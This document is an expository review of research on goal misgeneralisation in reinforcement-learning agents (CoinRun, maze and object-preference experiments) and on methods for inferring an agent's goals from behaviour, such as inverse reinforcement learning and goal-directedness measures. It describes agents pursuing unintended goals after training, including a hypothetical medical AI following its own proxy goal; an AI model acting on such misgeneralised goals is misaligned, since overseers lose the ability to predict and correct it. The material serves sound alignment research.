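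The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, avoiding the enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

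An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by measuring how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of each level missed it slightly less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. When just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often.

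Mouse C has a counterpart in their second experiment. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent still went to the corner. In a variant, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agent still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

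In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not reliably reach it by going to a fixed location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there.

A fourth experiment suggests that an agent can come to pursue a means as an end. The agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. This is stronger evidence than the useless key that Arghal and colleagues' language model picked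 up, because this agent learned its habit by reinforcement and kept to it even though the detours delayed its reward.

These tests show that an agent is not pursuing the intended goal, but they don't show what it is pursuing instead. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but the CoinRun agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something different. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible.

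Langosco and colleagues made the distinction between a wrong goal and lost competence precise by comparing two explanations of a path. On one explanation, the policy is an "agent" heading for some target cell. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to a move. The probability of a path τ on each explanation is an average over the possibilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | target) × p(target)

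p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | rule) × p(rule)

A policy counts as goal-directed if its paths are more likely to have come from an agent than not, whether or not its target is the intended one. On a 20 by 20 grid, paths that led efficiently to the wrong cell had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths from a policy that knew only one route and wandered at random when it started off that route. Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths to resemble the different kinds of failure. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they could not run it on the CoinRun agents.

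All these comparisons are between a policy and the goal its designers intended. Within each experiment, agents with different random starting points behaved consistently. The experiments therefore include many counterparts of mouse C, but no pair like mice A and C that had the same training and then behaved differently.

### The same training with different seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found such pairs by repeating the line-and-gem experiment many times. They first noticed a flaw in the original experiment. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the red line vanish in about half of the levels but the gem in only about a fifth. Agents may therefore have sometimes chosen the gem because they could not see the line.

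They built a simpler 5 by 5 maze with pure colours, in which both objects stayed visible. The first agent they trained still preferred the gem. They then trained over 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured each agent's competence and preference separately. Competence was the number of steps the agent took to reach an object, which averages about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for one that moves at random. Preference was how often the agent reached one object before the other over 1,000 levels. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference.

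Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference and were just as competent. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most of these agents remained competent. All the agents had trained on the same reward by the same procedure, so the random seed alone was enough to change which object an agent went to.

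Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the explanation lies in how the network receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel or both. Nothing in training favours one channel over the other. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on a yellow line against a black background, then gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

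An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer a green line to a red line, and a yellow gem, which contains green, to a red line. The two preferences were correlated across the 100 agents, but one accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), so something else must explain the rest. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against black. The line is visible in only one channel, so these agents should all have behaved alike. When they were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why.

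Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained on a white line. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. They searched for outliers across 11 different tests, so finding some isn't surprising, but each result rests on 1,000 levels and is unlikely to be due to luck. A researcher who trained 20 or 30 agents would probably not have found an agent like Agent-439.

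### A different goal or a different way of seeing?

A green line on a black background does not appear in the red channel, so an agent that relies on that channel may go to the yellow gem because it is the only object the agent can detect. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both objects and may choose the line because of its familiar shape. If both explanations are right, both agents would choose a line over a gem whenever they could see both. They would have the same goal but differ in what they can detect.

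If someone points out the missed apples, the gardener will go back for them. These agents can't be corrected this way, because they have no memory and the episode ends as soon as they touch an object. The descriptions "it seeks yellow lines but recognises them by their red light" and "it seeks whatever is bright in the red channel" therefore predict the same choices in every maze. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse, which is aware only of searching for something yellow, raises the same difficulty.

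An agent that goes to the gem when both objects are present may favour the gem, or it may be unable to detect the green line. Putting the line in a maze by itself can show which. If the agent reaches the line in about 4 steps, it can detect both objects and favours the gem. If it takes about 96 steps, it probably can't detect the line, and its choice of the gem is no evidence that it favours gems over lines.

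Agent-8894's preferences are hard to explain by blindness to one colour. It was trained on a yellow line and preferred a green line to a red one, which suggests that it relied on the green channel. But it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, although only the gem is visible in the green channel. It seems to have responded to both colours, and more strongly to shape.

The same doubt applies to CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. An agent that runs past the coin may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it but not sought it. Telling which may require evidence of whether the network represents the coin at all.

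### One score for each object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's choices among many objects were consistent with one another, since a preference between two objects could be an isolated quirk. Their agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape in 8 by 8 mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. Another 96 began as copies of these and then trained on a red or black object, for a total of 108.

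Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. During training, these agents had seen only one object at a time, so they had never been directly rewarded for choosing one object over another.

For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score using the Elo chess rating system. If one object's score is d points higher than another's, the agent should choose it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points. If a cross leads a ring by 200 points and the ring leads a diamond by 200, the cross leads the diamond by 400, and the agent should choose the cross over the diamond 91 per cent of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers crosses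 to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. This average covers about 300 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in at least one stage. It excludes near-ties, where an agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

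Coherent choices support attributing goals to an agent because the attribution then helps predict what the agent will do. Twenty-four scores replace 276 separate preferences and also predict choices that were not used to fit them. This meets the unity condition, which requires that attributing a goal tie together episodes that otherwise have little in common. An agent that had broken down in unfamiliar mazes would not have chosen so predictably. But a light sensor that always turned towards the brighter of two lamps would also be perfectly coherent, so a score may measure how strongly an object sets off the agent's detector rather than how much the agent favours it.

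Shape influenced these agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more than shape with the gem. Image size may partly explain the difference, since objects in the original maze could shrink to between one and four pixels, too few to show much of a shape, while Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

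Earlier goals also affected what agents favoured after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured red even more strongly, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1.4, and all feature values start at 0 and change at the same rate.

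| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond persist because later training doesn't lower them. In the third row, red is already worth 0.7 when the agent starts training on the red cross, so red and cross share only another 0.7. All three agents value the red cross at 1.4 and would do equally well on their final task, but they would behave differently if they met a blue diamond.

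In the full model, features change at different speeds and affect one another. This model used the agent's training history to predict its preferred object, and was right for 88 per cent of the pairs used to fit the model. A version that used only the last stage of training was right for 77 per cent, while one that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the seed alone can change an agent's preferences, so a difference between two particular agents may not be due to their histories. Patterns that hold on average across many agents are more reliable. The agents trained in two stages also did not all receive the same rewards during training, so they do not show different goals arising from a single reward.

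### When a policy loses competence

A policy may miss an outcome because it no longer has the skills to reach it, not because it has a different goal. The simplest check is whether it reaches some other outcome efficiently. The CoinRun agent got to the end of the level, whereas the taxis that Gross and colleagues tested on longer tasks ran out of fuel without reaching any particular destination. Similarly, when a robot with an unusual gait falls over after an injury, the fall shows a limit of the gait rather than a different goal.

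This check is less useful when a policy partly succeeds. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return with the agent's capabilities − random return)

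A score of 1 means the agent used its capabilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did no better than acting at random.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and an agent that measures carefully could build one of 18. If it builds one of 16.5, it scores 0.5, because it has gained only half of the 3 centimetres its abilities allow. Another agent that builds a tower of 16.5 scores 1 if it is so poor at measuring that this is the best it can do, because it has used its abilities fully.

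Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's capability by splitting the task into parts and testing the model on each part separately. They record the size of its errors when it only has to estimate the height of a block, then simulate the towers it would build with errors of that size. In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic this way. Most did not make full use of their capabilities, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but on a task that combined planning and building it did no better than the other models.

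The measure assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the parts as on the whole. It also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may also be pursuing a goal it acquired in training, such as finishing quickly. A low score therefore shows that something other than ability kept the agent from the stated goal, but not what it was. Calculating a score for each candidate outcome would help when comparing two policies. A CoinRun agent that scored near 1 for reaching the end of the level and near 0 for reaching the coin would be a much clearer case of a different goal than one that scored low for both.

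### When policies believe different things

Two fully competent policies with the same goal can also diverge because they expect different results from the same action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that act as if they had a world model, a set of assumptions about what causes what, and used it to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is according to the agent's goal.

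One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. A blood pressure variable is 1 for patients of types 1 and 4 and 0 for the others. The AI's utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. Treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so an AI that has learned these effects correctly gives everyone treatment 1.

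Now suppose the patients also take a second drug that sets the blood pressure variable to 1 for everyone. Two world models, M1 and M2, agree on everything that happened before the drug but disagree about what happens after it. In the table, 1 means the treatment works.

| Patient type | Blood pressure before the drug | Treatment 0 before | Treatment 1 before | Treatment 0 after, M1 | Treatment 1 after, M1 | Treatment 0 after, M2 | Treatment 1 after, M2 |
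|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure variable was already 1, and the two models make the same predictions for them. The models' predictions differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has yet seen how these patients respond to treatment when the variable is 1. An AI with model M1 keeps giving them treatment 1, while an AI with M2 switches to treatment 0, because each expects its chosen treatment to work 80 per cent of the time.

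These two AIs behave identically in training. After the shift they choose differently, though each still acts competently given its beliefs. The divergence criterion implies that they have different goals, but both want the treatment to work. The criterion is wrong here because it doesn't account for their beliefs.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general limit on what an observer can predict in such cases. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and that the agent's world model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. After an intervention fixes a variable, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would be better even under the assumptions least favourable to that alternative. The observer uses the training results for cases where the variable already had its new value, and must assume that in all other cases the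 alternative fails and the decision in question succeeds.

In the medical example, 40 per cent of patients already had the new value. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half, or 20 per cent of all patients. The outcomes for the other 60 per cent are unknown. To rule out treatment 0, the observer has to assume that it would work for all of that 60 per cent and that treatment 1 would work for none, which gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 1 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had already had the new value.

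How much the observer can predict depends on how common the new conditions were in training. Observing an agent that has also learned what its decisions do in other environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent knows that something has changed without knowing how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour they have seen.

These limits hold even though the observer knows the agent's utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that an agent may instead have learned a goal that matched the training objective only during training. Bellot and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which the AI pursues its own idea of a patient's health. If that idea agrees with the measured outcome at least 90 per cent of the time when the treatment works, one worst-case figure falls from −0.4 to −0.64 and the other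 from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, both figures fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from past behaviour about what the AI will do.

New information can help separate beliefs from goals. If both medical AIs learn how patients taking the drug respond to treatment, their predictions will come to agree, and so will their choices. Two agents with different goals could agree on all the facts and still choose differently. The agents would have to get this information without further training on reward, because such training can also change their goals, as it did with Brown and Young's agents. A network with fixed weights and no memory can't learn from what it sees, so this test doesn't work on the maze and CoinRun agents.

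### When divergence shows a difference in goals

Divergence supports a claim that two policies have different goals if each reaches its own outcome reliably and more often than it would by accident, and if each is able to detect and reach the other's outcome. A policy is able to do this if it has the necessary perception and skill, whether or not it ever does. Mouse C will never go to cheese outside the corner, but if that counted as an inability, no policy could qualify as having a different goal.

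Different outcomes also don't show that two policies have different goals if both outcomes achieve the same goal equally well. Suppose a grid has one piece of cheese in the top-left corner and another in the bottom-right, each four steps from the start. Mouse A goes up to the first and mouse B goes right to the second, although both only want cheese as soon as possible. If someone moves the bottom-right piece one step closer, A will go right as well. A mouse that still chose the top-left piece would be giving up reward to reach it, which is evidence that it favours that piece in particular.

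Finally, the policies must not diverge merely because they expect different things to happen. An observer can be fairly confident of this if conditions like those after the shift were common in training, or if both policies have had a chance to learn the new effects of their actions. It also helps if the shift moves things without changing how they work. Moving the cheese doesn't change what a step to the right does, but a drug that alters blood pressure may change what a treatment does.

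None of these experiments made all of these checks on two policies with the same training. The CoinRun agents had the skills to reach the coin, but Langosco and colleagues did not establish that they recognised it. Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents may not have detected the object they passed over. Agent-8894 is a better candidate because it apparently responded to both the red line and the yellow gem, and went to the line. Showing that an agent with the same training and the opposite preference had a different goal would still require checking that it could see the red line.

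## Comparing the reward functions inferred from behaviour

Divergence shows that two policies reach different outcomes, but not how much either favours one outcome over another. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes. This suggests a second criterion, under which two policies have different goals if different reward functions best explain their behaviour.

The reward function that best explains a policy may differ from the one used in training. Mouse C trained on a reward for cheese, but a reward for reaching the corner predicts its behaviour better once the cheese has moved. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that explains a given policy, meaning one on which the policy does well.

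### Which rewards fit one policy

Suppose an observer knows how the environment works, knows the agent's discount factor and assumes that its policy is optimal. Ng and Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, worked out exactly which reward functions are then possible. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write their condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

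R lists the reward for arriving in each state. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives each state's value, the discounted reward the agent collects from there on if it follows the observed policy π. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under π and under action a. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to at least as much value as any other action.

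A corridor of three cells is small enough to work through. A mouse steps right from every cell, and at the right-hand end it keeps pushing against the wall. If the rewards for the left, middle and right cells are l, m and r, and γ is 0.9, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

r ≥ m

0.9r + 0.1m ≥ l

If the first failed, the mouse would do better to turn back from the right-hand end. If the second failed, it would do better to stay at the left-hand end.

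| Rewards (l, m, r) | What the mouse would be like | Fits the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | Seeks the right-hand end | Yes |
| (0, 0.9, 1) | Likes the middle almost as much | Yes |
| (0.9, 0, 1) | Likes the left-hand end almost as much | Yes |
| (−1, 0, 0) | Only wants to get away from the left-hand end | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | Doesn't care where it is | Yes |
| (0.95, 0, 1) | Likes the left-hand end slightly too much to leave it | No |

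Because the inequalities are linear, the rewards that satisfy them form a convex region with flat sides. Watching the mouse in a second environment adds more inequalities, which can shrink the region but never enlarge it. If the observer sees only one walk instead of the whole policy, they have fewer inequalities, so the region is larger.

### A reward for every habit

In a single environment, the criterion is too easy to satisfy. On the training grid, an observer can explain mouse A with a reward of 1 for the top-right corner and 0.01 for each cell on the left edge, which makes A's route the only optimal one. Putting the 0.01 bonus on the bottom edge instead does the same for B. The observer could conclude that A likes the left edge and B likes the bottom edge, and that they therefore have different goals, even though they share one. A and C do have different goals, but they take the same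 action in every cell, so exactly the same rewards fit both and the criterion can't separate them.

Any two policies have a reward in common, because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal. Checking for a shared reward therefore doesn't help compare them. Excluding the zero reward isn't enough, because a reward of −1 for entering the start cell and 0 for everything else also fits all three mice, none of which ever steps back into that cell.

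Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result about methods such as DIAYN, which train a set of policies, called skills, without any task reward. These methods maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. This quantity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's state occupancy and the average occupancy of the whole set.

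The proof relies on the set of achievable occupancies being convex with flat sides. Any occupancy that is not at a corner of this set is a mixture of corners, and at least one of those corners lies farther from the average than the mixture does. Maximising the information therefore puts every skill at a corner. Each corner maximises some linear function of occupancy, and a reward that depends only on the state is such a function, so every skill is optimal for some state-dependent reward.

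An observer could use this to attribute a separate goal to every skill, although training rewarded the skills only for being recognisable. The last step of the proof also doesn't depend on how a policy was trained, so any policy whose occupancy lies at a corner is optimal for some reward.

The theorem doesn't imply that the skills cover all possible goals. Under a mild regularity condition, there are at most as many distinct skills as states (25 on the mice's grid), while there can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that a skill can realise any achievable occupancy. Real networks may not be able to, and their skills may then fall away from the corners.

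The word "best" in the criterion would help if there were a good rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. Ng and Russell proposed scoring each one by adding up, across all states, the margin by which the observed action beats the next best action, then subtracting a penalty for large rewards. The reward function with the highest score is chosen. If only the cheese carries reward, up and right tie in 16 cells, so the margin for mouse A in those cells is zero. A small extra reward for the top row makes going up strictly better in all 16, which raises the score unless the penalty is heavy. The rule will therefore tend to infer a preference for going up from A's style and a preference for going right from B's, when neither mouse has one.

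### Watching a policy in many environments

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that fit the data. They point out that most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. Rewards inferred this way for two policies could differ even if the policies were identical, because each reward is an arbitrary choice.

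Their alternative is to choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set, and to report that error. Suppose we want to know how much more a mouse values reaching cheese in the bottom-right corner than reaching the empty top-right corner. Reaching either one ends the episode and is worth between 0 and 1, and nothing else carries reward. Training behaviour doesn't constrain the difference, so it can be anything from −1 to 1. The best answer is 0, with a worst-case error of 1.

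Now the observer moves the cheese to a spot four steps from the start, while the old corner is eight steps away. With γ at 0.9, A's walk to the cheese shows only that its reward for the cheese is at least 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of its reward for the corner, so the difference (cheese minus corner) lies between −0.34 and 1. C walks to the corner, so its difference lies between −1 and 0, and the two ranges still overlap. If the observer then starts A one step from the old corner and A still heads for the cheese, five steps away, A's range narrows to between 0 and 1. The two ranges then share only 0, which is possible only for a mouse that doesn't care about either outcome.

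Amin and Singh asked how precisely an observer can infer a reward function this way. Some ambiguity always remains, but it is harmless. If an agent's rewards for four states are (1, 2, 3, 4), subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which expresses the same preferences in different units. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, their effects and the discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1 makes them identical.

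This assumes that the task never ends. On the mice's grid, reaching the cheese ends the episode, so adding 1 to every reward would make a mouse avoid the cheese to keep collecting rewards.

The remaining ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can build any environment can remove this ambiguity quickly. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

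In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.7, the state is worth 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each round halves the range of possible indifference points for all states at once. The number of environments needed grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 25 states and an error of 0.01, about 17 environments are enough: five to find the best state, five to find the worst and seven to estimate the values in between.

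By this criterion, two policies have different goals if their rewards, once identified, are not equivalent. A and B share a goal, because a mouse that goes up only to break ties will stop as soon as going up earns it any less reward.

An observer can tell A and C apart only if each state records the cheese's position as well as the mouse's. If a state is only the mouse's position, the cheese is always in the corner by definition, and both mice have the same reward in every environment the observer could build. Walls and gambles would change their routes but never reveal whether they want the cheese or the corner. Including the cheese's position gives 625 states and raises the number of environments needed only to about 27, but the observer has to think of including it.

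Few observers can set up gambles between arbitrary states, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 maze. One cell was worth 10 to the agent, five cells were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings misjudged the reward of at least one cell by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible reduced the largest error to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 when mazes were chosen at random.

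Walls can also show how much an agent values one place relative to another. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, the agent heads for cell x whenever it can get there reasonably quickly, but goes to cell y when x is 11 steps away and y is only four. If γ is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth as much.

The method assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment. A trained network with fixed weights doesn't work out a new plan when someone changes what its actions do. If a step to the right instead sent mouse A to one of two distant cells at random, its network would still output some action, and the observer would read that action as a preference. Because the method presupposes that the agent has a reward function, it can't establish that a network has one. The method is safer to use with changes the network can handle, such as moving the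 cheese and perhaps the walls, but these changes reveal less.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Training rewards often depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. This creates further ambiguity, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

Part of it comes from potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each step from s to s′:

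R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is 0 where an episode ends. Suppose Φ is 1 in the top-left corner of the mice's grid and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. A mouse then gets an extra 0.9 for entering that corner and loses 1 for leaving it on the next step. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 and cancels the gain. A mouse that stays in the corner loses 0.1 per step, and these discounted losses also add up to 0.9 in the end. Over a whole episode, all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

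Shaping therefore never changes which policies are optimal in any environment with the same discount factor. But the new reward function includes a bonus of 0.9 for the top-left corner, which mouse A passes through and mouse B doesn't, and a reader might mistake that bonus for a goal. So before comparing two inferred rewards, we need to remove any difference that shaping could produce.

Actions with uncertain results also make the reward ambiguous. If a step on a slippery floor leads to one of two cells with equal probability, only the average reward affects what the agent should do, so rewards of 1 and 0 for the two cells fit its behaviour as well as rewards of 0 and 1. If someone dries the floor so that the step always leads to the first cell, the step earns 1 under the first assignment and 0 under the second. Steps that can't happen in the observed environment can have any reward.

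An inferred reward may therefore predict nothing about a changed environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's effects have changed, one can choose any average value for that action in the new environment and find a reward that produces it and still fits the old behaviour. This result requires that rewards can depend on the state reached. It does not contradict Amin and Singh, who consider only rewards that depend on the state alone and who combine observations from many environments. Skalse and colleagues also expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

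### When the observer misjudges the agent

Real agents are rarely optimal, so many methods assume noisy optimality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best return available after that action and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Its choices reveal how much better one action is than another. If β is 1 and it chooses up 73 per cent of the time and right 27 per cent, then up must be worth 1 more than right. A perfect agent would always go up, however small the difference. In another common model, the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

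Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when such an assumption is wrong. The Boltzmann model tolerates some errors, while the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none. Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent, as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The inferred reward ranks all the other policies correctly only if the observer's sole mistake is the value of β.

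The models also handle differences in style badly. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses equally good actions equally often, so if mouse A goes up every time, a method that assumes this model will conclude that up is worth much more than right. In one version of perfect optimality that Skalse and Abate analyse, the agent takes every optimal action with some probability, so the observer would infer that going right is not optimal. An observer can instead assume that the agent may break ties in any way, but Skalse and Abate prove that its behaviour then no longer determines even which policies are optimal. For a pair like A and B, the observer must either mistake the difference in style for a difference in reward or leave the reward more uncertain.

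All of these models can infer the wrong rewards if they assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose a mouse with a discount factor γ of 0.7 can reach a small piece of cheese in two steps or a large piece in six, and values the small piece at 30 per cent of the large one. It takes the small piece, because the four extra steps reduce the relative value of the large one to 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.99 will conclude that the mouse values the small piece at 96 per cent or more of the large one. A second mouse with the same tastes and a γ of 0.99 will take the large piece. The observer will wrongly conclude that the two mice have different tastes, because it assumes that they have the same discount factor.

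Skalse and Abate show that no such error is small enough to be safe. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated. An error in the discount factor or in the effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of almost 0.5 or more from the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can have a similar effect. These are worst cases, and for errors in the policy the proof relies on rewards that are close to zero everywhere, which Skalse and Abate think unlikely in practice. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the rewards it produces.

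Inferring the agent's rationality along with its reward doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a learner that infers both from the same behaviour and prefers simple explanations can always settle on degenerate ones. A mouse that wants cheese and is good at getting what it wants takes the same steps as one that hates cheese and reliably does the worst thing for itself.

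### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer with a list of candidate goals can measure how well each one predicts the policy, instead of searching through all possible rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, based on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

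The calculation starts from a utility function U, which puts a number on each outcome. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies describe how agents pursuing U would behave at different levels of skill, with no other assumptions about them. The score of the observed policy π is

MEG(π) = max E_π[Σ (log p(d) − log(1/n))].

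Here p(d) is the probability that one of these model policies assigns to the decision d that the agent made, n is the number of options, the sum runs over all decisions, and the maximum picks the model policy that predicts best. A score of 0 means U predicts the behaviour no better than random guessing.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model policy does too, and the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing would give log ½, or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or log 2, which is the highest score for one choice between two options.

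The same formula can compare two policies. One mouse always follows the cheese and another always goes to the right-hand end. If the cheese is always on the right, both mice always go right, and each scores 0.69 for both "cheese" and "right-hand end". If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the cheese-follower goes right only half the time. The best model of a right-seeking agent predicts that mouse's choices no better than chance, so the mouse scores 0 for "right-hand end". The mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for "cheese". The table includes two cases in between.

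| Share of trials with cheese on the right | Each mouse's score for its own goal | Each mouse's score for the other's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

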